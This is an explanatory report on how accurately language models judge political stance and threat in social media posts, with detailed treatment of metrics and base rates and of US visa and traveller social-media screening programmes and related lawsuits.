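# How reliably language models judge political stance and threat in social media histories

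## What are the models asked to judge, and how is accuracy measured?

Social media screening means examining what people post online to decide something about them, such as whether to grant a visa. For years officers did most of this by hand. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language, can read far more posts than an officer can, and in many languages. According to the Brennan Center's *Government's Growing Trove of Social Media Data*, the US State Department promised to use AI in its "Catch and Revoke" programme to search visa holders' accounts for ostensible "pro-Hamas" activity.

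Researchers usually measure how well a model's judgment of a single post, on one named subject, matches one set of human answers. An officer wants to know something about a person, and much of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence comes from this difference.

### Four judgements about one post

An invented post might read, "Great, another tax cut. Just what we needed." The wording follows an example in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

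The post's sentiment, the emotional tone of its words, is positive. Its stance is the author's position on a named target, here tax cuts, and can be in favour, against or neither. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition. A post is sarcastic if its author means the opposite of what the words say. A sincere shopkeeper and a sarcastic union member could both have written these eight words while holding opposite stances, and the text alone doesn't show which of them did. A threat is a statement that announces, urges or endorses harm to others, and the post contains none on either reading. If the author had added "Somebody should burn the Treasury down", the stance would be fairly clear, but a judge would have to decide whether the sentence urges arson or only expresses frustration.

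Sentiment is the easiest of the four to mistake for another. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", one of Burnham's examples, is positive in sentiment but anti-Trump in stance. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) tested how well sentiment alone predicts stance. They had people label more than 4,000 tweets for both, then converted the sentiment labels into stances using whichever rule worked best for each of five targets. Even with perfect sentiment labels, this method had an average F1 score (explained below; the maximum is 1) of only 0.53. A simple classifier trained on fragments of words reached 0.58.

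The correct label also depends on the target. Mohammad and colleagues quote a tweet that begins "The pregnant are more than walking incubators". Its stance is "in favour" if the target is the legalisation of abortion, but "against" if the target is the pro-life movement. In about a third of their tweets, the opinion was about something other than the target, so annotators had to infer the stance. Screening depends heavily on such inferences. Opposing a tax cut, for example, is weak evidence that someone opposes a government, and even weaker evidence that they are hostile to a country.

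### From an account to a flag

Classifying a post is one of about six steps. Somebody must first match accounts to a person, then collect and translate the posts, select some of them, classify each one, combine the results into a judgement of the person, and pass any flags to an officer. A flag marks a post or person as needing attention but is not yet a decision.

If an applicant is matched to the wrong account, the posts being read are a stranger's. Some visa applicants may have to list the usernames they used in the past five years, according to Stanford University's *Social Media Vetting US Visa Applications*. This reduces the problem but misses any account the applicant leaves out. The US immigration service, USCIS, piloted a matching tool in 2016 and dropped it because of its low "match confidence". The accounts it found did not always belong to the applicants, and officers had to recheck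 them by hand. The Homeland Security inspector general's *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017) also criticized USCIS for setting no benchmark for success.

Matching tools have since improved a great deal. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and had a model with web search try to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, so about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. All 338 users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, which probably made them easier to find than most. Lermen and colleagues also point out that when a true match is unlikely to exist, any match a tool offers is probably false.

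Posts can lose their context when they are collected, so a reply may arrive without the remark it answered. Translation adds more mistakes. ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* reports that USCIS conceded in its manual that online translation services may "occasionally" fail on dialect or colloquial text, and that it let individual officers decide whether to call in an expert.

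Selecting which posts to include can misrepresent a person even when every post is genuine. One method that Sucu and colleagues tested scores posts by political vocabulary, with one point for a word such as "vote", two for a party name and three for a hot-button word such as "abortion" or "immigration". It fills 60% of the sample with the highest-scoring posts and the rest with posts on varied topics. The resulting sample makes the person look more political than their full account does, though the method is sensible if the aim is to guess their politics.

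The classifier may then misread a post, for instance by taking sarcasm literally. At the combining step, a mistake can spread. Sucu and colleagues had models condense each person's history into a profile with a political leaning, a few supporting examples and a note of whom the person praises or attacks. They then placed that profile before the next post to be classified. The method often helps, but a wrong profile can bias the classification of every later post. Finally, the officer may accept a false flag or dismiss a true one.

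### How a language model works as a classifier

The oldest automatic method, keyword matching, searches for words on a list. It would find the tax post but could not tell which side its author is on. It would also miss coded language. Burnham notes that among American conservatives, "come and take it" expresses support for gun ownership without mentioning guns.

Trained classifiers came next. People label perhaps one or two thousand examples, and a program learns which patterns go with which label. On tweets about Donald Trump, Burnham found in 2023 that classifiers built on word counts were right 76 or 77% of the time, compared with 81 to 85% for small language models that he trained further on the same examples. However, trained classifiers may need new labelled examples for each new target.

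A large language model can classify a post from an instruction alone, without labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot use. The prompt in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) is typical. It defines stance classification, names the target, supplies the statement and requires a one-word answer, FAVOR or AGAINST. Allowing only these two answers pushes the model to label the tax post as one or the other, whatever the evidence. Some models answered "neutral" anyway, so Dubreuil and colleagues computed F1 scores for favour and against only and reported the neutral answers separately.

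Other prompts let the model answer without picking a side. Those in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) offer "left-, right-wing or neutral". The neutral option is useful but ambiguous, because it covers both a balanced opinion and no opinion at all. When Mohammad and colleagues gave annotators separate options for the two, the annotators labeled fewer than 1% of tweets as truly neutral, so a post without a visible stance usually just lacks evidence of what the writer thinks.

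Researchers can also ask a model to explain its label. Sucu and colleagues required the label first and the explanation second, so the explanation could not have guided the label. A reviewer can check the explanation against the post, but it is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. The alternative is to ask for reasoning first, which tripled the cost of using GPT-4 in Burnham's test and did not visibly improve accuracy.

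The definition in the prompt deserves the most suspicion, because a model may not apply it. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), extra label descriptions, instructions and examples tended to go with higher and steadier scores, but a higher score does not prove that the model used the definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shuffling definitions among labels, so that "rally", for example, carried the definition of another kind of protest. On news reports of US protests, the small open model Mistral-7B followed the supplied definition in 10.8% of cases and the label's original meaning in 55.8%. If an agency gave such a model its own legal definition of "threat", the model could still judge by the everyday meaning of the word.

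Newer models seem better at this. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) rewrote a vague codebook (the written rules for assigning labels) and gave it to 13 models. The latest was GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Most of the recent models moved closer to the human coders, while Mistral-7B and another small model did worse. But the new rules made a concept more precise without contradicting its usual meaning, so this was an easier test than shuffled definitions.

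### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a tool checks 1,000 posts for threats. Scoring it requires a reference label for each post, which is the answer that counts as correct.

| | Reference label: threat | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 972 | 974 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
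|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all posts the tool gets right | (8 + 972) / 1,000 | 98% |
| Base rate | Share of true cases among all posts | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of true cases flagged | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless posts left alone | 972 / 990 | 98.2% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless posts flagged | 18 / 990 | 1.8% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are true cases | 8 / 26 | 31% |
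| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 2 × 8 / (2 × 8 + 18 + 2) | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | (0.9800 − 0.9645) / (1 − 0.9645) | 0.44 |

The tool is 98% accurate, but 18 of its 26 flags (69%) are wrong. Harmless posts outnumber threats by 99 to 1, so the tool's small error rate on harmless posts produces more false flags than there are real threats. A tool that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate and miss every threat. A seller could also truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 1.8%, but that rate doesn't show how likely a flag is to be correct.

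Kappa corrects for chance agreement. The tool flags 2.6% of posts and the reference labels mark 1% as threats, so two judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree on 96.45% of posts. Kappa is the share of the remaining 3.55 percentage points that the tool achieves, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha makes the same correction for any number of judges. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that the mix of labels would produce by chance. In four of the 14 political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and the human coders agreed on more than 85% of texts but had an alpha below 0.45.

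The mix of posts affects some measures far more than others. If the same tool judged 500 threats and 500 harmless posts, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, its precision would rise from 31% to 98% and its F1 from 0.44 to 0.88. Researchers often build test sets with a similar mix. Dubreuil and colleagues deliberately balanced favourable and unfavourable posts, and Mohammad and colleagues drew equal numbers of tweets from supportive, hostile and ambiguous hashtags. A high F1 score on such a set does not predict a high score in visa screening, where true cases are presumably rare. Sensitivity and specificity are more likely to hold there, provided the posts are similar.

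F1 scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Stance researchers commonly average the F1 scores for "favour" and "against". In the 2016 competition run by Mohammad and colleagues, the winner among 19 teams scored 0.678 on one version of this average. A baseline that gave every tweet the most common stance for its target scored 0.652.

These measures all count errors per post, and the error rate per person can be much higher. Suppose a tool with a false positive rate of 1.8% checks 200 harmless posts by one person, and a single flagged post is enough to flag the person. If errors are independent, the chance of a false flag is about 97%. Real errors cluster because people repeat their own jokes and phrases, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 1.8%.

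### Where the reference labels come from

The correct labels most often come from a majority vote of paid annotators. Mohammad and colleagues collected answers from about eight people for each tweet and kept the label only if at least 60% agreed. This removed 28% of the items and raised agreement from 73.1% to about 82%. The published test is therefore easier than the full set of tweets would have been, and a visa officer can't leave out unclear cases in the same way.

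Experts can label the posts instead. For *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021), five of the researchers labelled the tweets themselves. When both readers of a tweet were very confident, they almost always agreed. Neither reader was very confident about 61% of the tweets on pandemic lockdowns, and alpha for those tweets was 0.40. Parents' complaints about home-schooling were a typical example of tweets that were hard to label, because many of these parents supported the lockdown that caused it.

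People's own statements of their politics can conflict with how annotators read their posts, though such statements seem to be the best standard. Joseph and colleagues had survey answers from the 1,129 people whose tweets they read. Leaving aside neutral answers, about 25% of those whom the annotators judged anti-Trump had given a pro-Trump answer in the survey. That share would probably be smaller without the researchers' deliberate sampling of similar numbers from each camp, because Biden voters outnumbered Trump voters almost two to one among all their respondents. Some people had changed their minds between survey and tweet, others may have expressed different views in public, and both the survey and the annotations contained errors. Sucu and colleagues used the political affiliation that forum members had declared, so a model can be marked wrong on a post that contains no trace of its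 author's politics.

Disagreement among annotators also limits how high a model can score. If seven people in ten call the tax post sarcastic and three call it sincere, no single answer can match more than 70% of them. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats such disagreement as a ceiling on accuracy. The best recent models may already be near that ceiling on some tasks. In the seven tasks where Nakamura and colleagues' three human coders agreed most, the coders' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral-7B had agreement with them between 0.47 and 0.64. The models also did worse on texts that the coders disagreed about. They matched a third coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66% when those two differed.

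These coders had no training or practice round, so a practised team might set a higher benchmark. Agreement gives an applicant only limited reassurance, because the survey comparison shows that careful readers can agree with each other and still be wrong about the author. Rewriting the codebook with clearer rules raised agreement among the human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64. This suggests that an agency looking for something as loosely defined as "hostility" would struggle to measure its tool's accuracy until it had written down what counts as hostile.

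Reference labels can also come from people who have already seen the model's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided. This score rose significantly when the labels came from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions. An agency could overstate its screening tool's accuracy in the same way if it scored the tool against decisions officers made after seeing its flags.

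## Who screens travellers' social media, and what is known about the tools?

Four US agencies look at what foreigners post online. The State Department vets visa applicants and can revoke visas it has issued. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) vets applicants for green cards, work permits and citizenship. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) screens travellers, including those who need no visa, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) investigates people already in the country.

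The agencies publish a fair amount about whom they screen but little about how they do it. The best-known claim about AI, that the State Department uses it to find "pro-Hamas" students, comes from unnamed officials who spoke to one news outlet in March 2025. Court records released since then describe human analysts working through a list of names from a private website.

### Visa applicants

Visa applicants have had to list their recent social media accounts since 2019, according to the digital rights group EFF. Since 2025, the State Department has ordered consular officers to examine these accounts for a growing number of visa classes, in what it calls an online presence review. Applicants must also set their profiles to public.

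The latest additions, foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican professionals, appear in the State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026). The earlier dates below come from the March version of the same notice, the University of Washington's *Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Dept. of State Announces Expanded Screening*.

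| Date | Visa classes added | Who they are for |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 (announced) | F, M, J | Students and exchange visitors |
| 15 December 2025 | H-1B, and H-4 for their dependants | Skilled workers and their families |
| 30 March 2026 | A-3, C-3 (domestic workers only), G-5, H-3 and their H-4 dependants, K, Q, R, S, T, U | Some holders of diplomatic and official visas, trainees, fiancés, cultural exchange participants, religious workers, witnesses, informants and victims |
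| 1 October 2026 | I, TN, TD | Foreign journalists; Canadian and Mexican professionals and their families |

Ordinary tourist and business visas (B-1 and B-2) are not on the list, although the department also says it applies its vetting standard "consistently across all visa applicants". For students, officers also check search results, news coverage and other public material. The September notice does not mention AI or any other software. *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, noted that the department had not explained how officers would evaluate posts or which posts could affect a decision.

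Some of the instructions to officers have become public in other ways. According to EFF, Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered officials to refuse student applicants whose posts show "a hostile attitude toward U.S. citizens or U.S. culture". The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) describes the rules more narrowly. It quotes a cable of 25 March 2025 in which Rubio told officers that social media "may be indicative of ineligibility" and could raise questions about an applicant's credibility and purpose of travel. In a May 2025 pilot for applicants bound for Harvard, officers also had to consider whether having a private account or no account bore on the applicant's credibility.

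In December 2025, the department told officers to search the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of H-1B applicants for work in content moderation, fact-checking or online safety, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. If an applicant had been responsible for "censorship" of protected speech in the United States, the officer should seek a finding of ineligibility. An officer can read on a CV that someone worked as a fact-checker, but would usually have to infer a hostile attitude towards American culture. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked a department policy against "censorship" because researchers were likely to show that it targeted people for protected viewpoints and for content moderation work.

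### How many accounts do officials read?

USCIS announced in April 2025 that it would treat antisemitic activity on social media as a ground for denying applications. In August it extended its social media vetting to everyone applying for a benefit it grants at its discretion. It completed 12,502 individual checks in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 50 per working day, which a small team could manage without AI.

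Much larger numbers appear in a lawsuit that three labour unions have brought against the government over what they call a mass surveillance programme. One of the unions is the UAW, which represents car workers and many university staff. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government monitors the online activity of every visa holder in the United States and that its systems could process the accounts of all 55 million people who hold US visas. The unions' evidence includes an August 2025 Associated Press article that cited officials as saying there was a plan to review all visa holders' accounts.

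The government's lawyers call that statement incorrect. They write that every visa holder is subject to "continuous vetting", but that the articles the unions cite don't establish that this includes reading everyone's social media. They also point out that the State Department announced an extension to H-1B applicants in December 2025, which would have been odd if it had been vetting every visa holder's accounts since August. This is a fair point about what the department had ordered, though it doesn't rule out a broader automated search by some office. Still, nobody has shown that officials have read the posts of all 55 million visa holders.

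### What officials said about "Catch and Revoke"

*State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (Axios, March 2025) broke the news of "Catch and Revoke", an "AI-fueled" effort. Citing senior State Department officials, it reported that the effort included "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts, looking for sympathy with terrorism expressed after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. One official said a visa could be revoked over a post that appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas". The same official called AI "one of the resources available to the government".

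None of the officials in the article named a product or explained what the AI did. The AI may have judged the posts, or only found accounts and collected posts for people to judge. The largest number in the article comes from a check that did not involve reading posts. Officials had looked up 100,000 people in a student database to see whether the government had revoked any visas after an arrest or a suspension.

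Later accounts add less confirmation than their number suggests, because some rely on the same Axios report. The UAW and the other unions quote Axios when they allege AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of accounts. Rubin (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping U.S. Immigration Enforcement*, also started from the Axios report and asked the agencies which contracts were behind the system, but they did not respond.

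Six days before the Axios story, Rubio had sent consulates a cable also titled "Catch and Revoke". The cable, which the federal judge Young (2025) quotes in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, told officers to use "whole-of-government law enforcement systems" to monitor visa holders. It also said they should generally revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. John Armstrong, the head of the department's consular bureau, testified that these instructions created no new legal authority but made officers more vigilant in using the authority they had.

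By May, the department had told its embassies and consulates that revocations had doubled. Closer monitoring of arrest records could have had the same effect, so the increase does not show that AI that reads social media posts was responsible. EFF counted more than 1,600 revoked student visas in 2025 and noted that the reasons varied.

### How officials found the student protesters

The most detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association. After a nine-day trial in July 2025, Judge William Young described how officials had chosen campus protesters for possible deportation.

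In early March, Homeland Security leaders told Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office of ICE's investigative branch, to review the more than 5,000 people listed by Canary Mission. This website, which Hatch hadn't heard of, claims to document people who promote hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Some names also came from another website, Betar US, and from senior officials.

The usual unit could not handle so many people, so the office assembled a "Tiger Team" of analysts from its counterterrorism, cyber, trade and other units. Hatch testified that a small number of analysts would have needed six months to review the list. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names, concentrating on people who had taken part in protests. Another ICE division turned the reports into referral letters, and the State Department decided what to do. Armstrong could revoke a visa himself,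 but for permanent residents he made a recommendation to Rubio.

The analysts were supposed to look for support for terrorist organisations, but nobody defined it for them. Hatch said they looked for "indicators" and did not judge whether an activity supported terrorism. The officials who received their reports do not seem to have made up for this. According to AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026), the referral letters presented unverified accusations from third parties as fact, and the official in charge approved every referral that reached him. Armstrong had no formal training or guidance on what counted as antisemitism or support for terrorism, and worked out his own definitions. He thought calling Israel an "apartheid state" could be grounds for deportation. AAUP is a party to the case, but it relies largely on the judge's findings, which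 it says the government does not explicitly contest on appeal.

Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, had her visa revoked on little evidence. She had co-written an opinion article criticizing the university's president over resolutions on divestment and the treatment of student protesters. A State Department memo recommended the revocation while acknowledging that Homeland Security had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public statements supporting a terrorist organisation. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation.

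The cable of 25 March 2025 bars consular officers from revoking a visa on mere suspicion, but the rule would not have helped Öztürk, because the Secretary of State may by statute revoke a visa at any time at his discretion. In her case, each office treated the previous office's output as stronger evidence than it was, and the last office had a legal power broad enough to act on it. A flag from a language model could pass through the same chain.

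These records don't show how much AI the government used elsewhere, because the judge allowed the plaintiffs to seek documents on only five people. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York writes that officials did not identify three permanent residents named in the unions' suit through "any surveillance technology or screening program". But Rubio suggested that most of the first 300 or so revocations were related to pro-Palestinian protests. AI may have been used in some of those, since it would have helped an office that had 5,000 names and too few analysts.

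### Where the lawsuits stand

Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that officials had set out to chill the free speech of noncitizens. In January 2026 he declared the policy of arresting and deporting people for pro-Palestinian advocacy unlawful and set it aside, but he did not grant the injunction the plaintiffs requested. Both sides appealed in February, and AAUP filed its main brief in August. The policy concerned people already in the United States, and consular vetting of applicants has continued to expand.

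The unions' suit bears more directly on AI because it challenges the surveillance itself. The government asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the unions had not shown an injury that would entitle them to sue and that challenges to deportations belong in the immigration courts. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the case to proceed, according to EFF (2026). The ruling does not establish that the allegations are true, but it makes it more likely that documents about the tools will become public, as documents about the Tiger Team did in the AAUP case.

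Screening may already be changing what people post. According to the same suit, 217 of the 257 respondents to a UAW member survey who were not US citizens said they had changed their social media activity because of the surveillance. People who are worried are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share is probably lower. Still, if many people delete posts or stop criticizing the government, their public accounts become a poorer guide to what they think, and people with something to hide have at least as much reason to delete it.

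### Visitors who need no visa

Citizens of 42 countries can make short visits to the United States without a visa if they first obtain an online permit called an ESTA. On 10 December 2025, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) announced in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that it was making five years of social media mandatory in the application. It also wanted family members' details and, "when feasible", old phone numbers, email addresses and biometric data that could include DNA.

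A year later the question was still optional. *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal* (van der Velde, 2026) reports that a search of the Federal Register on 3 December 2026 found no follow-up notice. CBP's FAQ page, last modified on 23 November, still included the sentence "The social-media question is optional."

CBP had published only a paperwork notice, though many news reports called the plan a proposed rule. To change a form, an agency normally publishes two such notices, and then the White House budget office (OMB) decides whether to approve the change. Comments on the first notice closed on 9 February 2026, and the second has not appeared.

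CBP's previous attempt to introduce a similar requirement got further than the current one has. CBP published a first notice in November 2021 and a second in February 2022. OMB then reviewed the proposal for 15 months, and the review ended in May 2023 with CBP "removing social media identifiers as a required field". The earlier proposal was milder, since applicants could have answered "none".

The plan may still return in a narrower form. In May 2026, Matt Davies, a CBP official, said it was "not focused on everyone." According to a travel news site that van der Velde cites, how much visitors had to disclose would depend on their other answers. Davies did not expect a final version before late 2026.

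### What the agencies disclose about their tools

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP, ICE and USCIS, maintains a public inventory of its uses of AI. When Rubin consulted it in March 2025, it listed close to 160 active uses, about 60 of them at CBP and 20 at ICE. One CBP entry is "Babel", a commercial tool that gathers social media and other public information on travellers who may need further screening. DHS says the tool uses AI to detect text and images and helps analysts "identify potential threats to the United States". The description fits the products of the company Babel Street, to which DHS has awarded more than $21 million in contracts over about a decade.

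To know how often such a tool is wrong, an outsider would need its sensitivity, its false positive rate, and the kinds of posts and languages it was tested on. The descriptions Rubin quotes cover Babel's purpose but include none of this. They also leave unclear whether the tool judges what a post means or only finds posts that match an analyst's search, and those two functions would fail in different ways.

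The UAW and its fellow plaintiffs also cite a document in which ICE justified buying from a company called Penlink without considering other suppliers. ICE wrote that the company's tools extract "meaningful intelligence that would not be feasible through manual searches alone". This claim, made to justify a purchase, is about speed and reach, and it leaves open how much of the intelligence is correct. Another of the unions' examples is a 2023 report by the news site 404 Media on a DHS tool for detecting "sentiment and emotion". If officials used such a tool to look for political hostility, they would be substituting sentiment for stance, and tests by Mohammad and colleagues showed that it is a poor substitute.

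Even less is publicly known about the State Department's tools. The government's lawyers write only that the agencies use "different technologies for different purposes". The published tests of language models are therefore evidence about what such models can do, but the models may or may not resemble the software officers use.

### The security case and the early pilots

The government justifies screening by the harm that one missed attacker could do. Armstrong said at the AAUP trial, "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11." The State Department's September notice states that "every visa adjudication is fundamentally a national security decision." A spokesperson told Reuters that the department was vetting every foreigner who seeks admission "to the maximum extent possible" (Lewis, 2026, *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*). The official who spoke to Axios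 thought it would be "negligent" to ignore publicly available information.

Few people would dispute that a visa officer should act on a public threat to kill someone. But screening everyone's accounts helps only if dangerous people reveal themselves in public posts and reviewers can tell those posts from the rest. None of these statements includes evidence on either point. They also cover only the threats that officials miss and leave out the harm to people whom officials refuse by mistake.

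The little field evidence available does not favour the programmes. The inspector general's 2017 review found that social media pilots for ICE's visa work, like the USCIS pilot, lacked "criteria for measuring performance to ensure they meet their objectives", Rubin reports. Officials therefore could not have known whether the pilots were working. EFF, which opposes the current programme, writes that by the government's own assessment, social media screening of visa applicants had not proved effective at identifying security threats.

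People have also misread posts without using AI. In 2012, according to EFF, border officers turned back an Irish citizen who had tweeted about going to "destroy America", which was slang for partying, and joked about digging up Marilyn Monroe's grave.

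## How well do models read political stance in a single post?

In the most recent test of single texts, GPT-5.6 chose the same stance label as human annotators 78.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did 74.8% of the time. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports the test, which used VAST, a collection of comments by newspaper readers. The significance of the 78.5% figure depends on how the annotators chose their labels and which comments GPT-5.6 got wrong.

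### The standard tests

Most English-language research relies on three collections.

| Test | Who wrote the posts | Targets | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | Twitter users | Atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, legal abortion; Donald Trump in a separate part | Favour, against, neither |
| P-Stance | Twitter users | Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders | Favour, against |
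| VAST | Readers commenting on *New York Times* debates | 5,634 topics, such as "charter schools" and "a Palestinian state" | Pro, con, neutral |

For SemEval-2016, Mohammad and colleagues searched for tweets ending in hashtags such as #HillNo and then deleted the hashtag, so annotators and programs had to work from the remaining words. They told annotators to treat a tweet that merely echoed somebody else's opinion, such as a retweet or a quote from a news story, as showing the tweeter's own stance. A model that scored perfectly on this test would therefore attribute some quoted opinions to the person who quoted them. The Trump part has only 707 tweets, according to *Friends and Enemies of Clinton and Trump* (2017).

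VAST covers far more topics, but most of its neutral examples are artificial. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, Allaway and McKeown (2020) had three crowd workers label each pair of comment and topic and took the majority answer. The workers agreed 75% of the time (alpha 0.427) and produced only 350 neutral examples. Allaway and McKeown then made almost 4,000 more by pairing comments with randomly drawn topics. A comment about looking up health problems online, for example, got the topic "home schoolers". Recognizing that this comment takes no side on home schooling is much easier than recognizing that a post about immigration takes no side on immigration.

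### Scores in 2026

Earlier models did much worse on VAST. *Finding Common Ground* (Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured 60.6% accuracy for GPT-4 and 66.7% for Llama 3 70B on 676 VAST examples. On P-Stance, Dubreuil and colleagues obtained F1 scores of 0.80 for Mistral-7B, 0.79 for GPT-3.5 and 0.48 for Falcon-7B. These results come from different prompts and samples, so the gap between them and GPT-5.6's results is only a rough measure of progress.

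Li and colleagues also tested their models on 2,584 Chinese posts, nearly all of them replies. One of the models, Jev, is a specialised program that picks an answer from a fixed list. The last column of the table shows how many posts each model labelled "favour" when the answer was "against", or the reverse, the worst mistake a model can make here.

| Model | Accuracy, VAST | Accuracy, Chinese posts | Stance reversed, Chinese posts |
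|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% | 35 (1.4%) |
| Jev | 78.1% | 58.4% | 373 (14.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% | 101 (3.9%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% | 275 (10.6%) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 74.5% | 54.6% | 462 (17.9%) |

The five models score within four points of each other on VAST. An agency choosing by VAST score and price would probably buy Jev, which classified the whole test for 7 cents, versus $3.90 for GPT-5.6. But Jev would get about one stance in seven backwards on the Chinese posts.

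GPT-5.6 almost never mistook support for opposition. Of its 655 errors on the Chinese posts, 620 involved the neutral label. In these cases, either the model labelled a post as taking a stance and the annotators labelled it neutral, or the reverse. Its F1 score for neutral was 0.82 on VAST and 0.59 on the Chinese posts. VAST's artificial neutral examples probably explain part of this gap, though the datasets also differ in language and format. VAST is therefore a poor test of the important error for a visa applicant, which is a neutral post labelled as hostile.

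These scores probably understate what the best models can now do. Li and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 posts at once, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, scored 79.3% on VAST after training on VAST's own examples, slightly higher than GPT-5.6. It did this by learning the annotators' habits, so a good part of the remaining error may come from the labels.

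### What happens when "neutral" is not allowed

Joseph and colleagues describe a widely shared tweet saying that staying at home with children is more stressful than going to work. If the target is pandemic lockdowns, the tweet, like the complaints about home-schooling, shows fatigue but not the author's stance.

The prompt used by Dubreuil and colleagues allows only FAVOR or AGAINST. A model might rate AGAINST as slightly more likely, say 55% to 45%, because the tweet complains about something a lockdown causes. It would then return only the word AGAINST, as it would for "End the lockdown now", so an officer who sees only the label could not tell the two cases apart. Li and colleagues avoided this by defining neutral to include any text "too ambiguous to label", which gives the model a correct answer for such tweets.

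Asking for a confidence rating also helps separate reliable guesses from unreliable ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o guess whether the author of a text was a Republican or a Democrat and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Its F1 score was around 0.5, no better than chance, for the texts with the lowest confidence and above 0.8 for those with the highest.

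But models can overuse the neutral option. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), annotators marked 67.5% of a set of tweets as opposing legal abortion. The small open models Mistral and Qwen found opposition in only 43.9%, and Zephyr in 27.9%, largely because they labeled tweets "none" instead. A screening tool that did this would raise fewer false flags but miss more people who hold the view.

A neutral label is also weak evidence that the author is a moderate. Joseph and colleagues found that annotators correctly identified almost none of the people who had given neutral answers in a survey. People seem to tweet about a subject mostly after they have made up their minds.

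### Unnamed targets, instructions and new topics

Models do best when a post names its target and says plainly what the author thinks. Mohammad and colleagues give the example "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup", which implies opposition to Donald Trump without naming him. A reader has to know that Trump was in the line-up to infer this.

In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) measured how much this kind of inference matters. They scored each post from 0 to 4 on seven features, including whether it names the target, how indirect it is and how much background knowledge it requires. They combined these scores into an index from 0 to 1, giving 65% of the weight to the average and 35% to the highest score, because a single severe difficulty can make a post unreadable. On the SemEval tweets, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 86% for easy posts (0.1 to 0.2) to 42% for medium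 ones (0.4 to 0.5) and 38% for hard ones (above 0.7).

The kind of error also changed with difficulty. The model labelled too many easy and middling posts "against", but it labelled three in four of the hardest posts (above 0.8) "none". The middling posts are the most worrying for screening, because a model tends to treat a hint in them as hostility. GPT-4o showed less of this tendency but labelled hard posts "none" even more often. Niu and Zhang tried 15 remedies, including web look-ups and debates between several copies of a model, but these often reduced one type of error while increasing the other. GPT-4o-mini had also graded the difficulty of the posts. Two other models gave similar grades, but no humans checked them.

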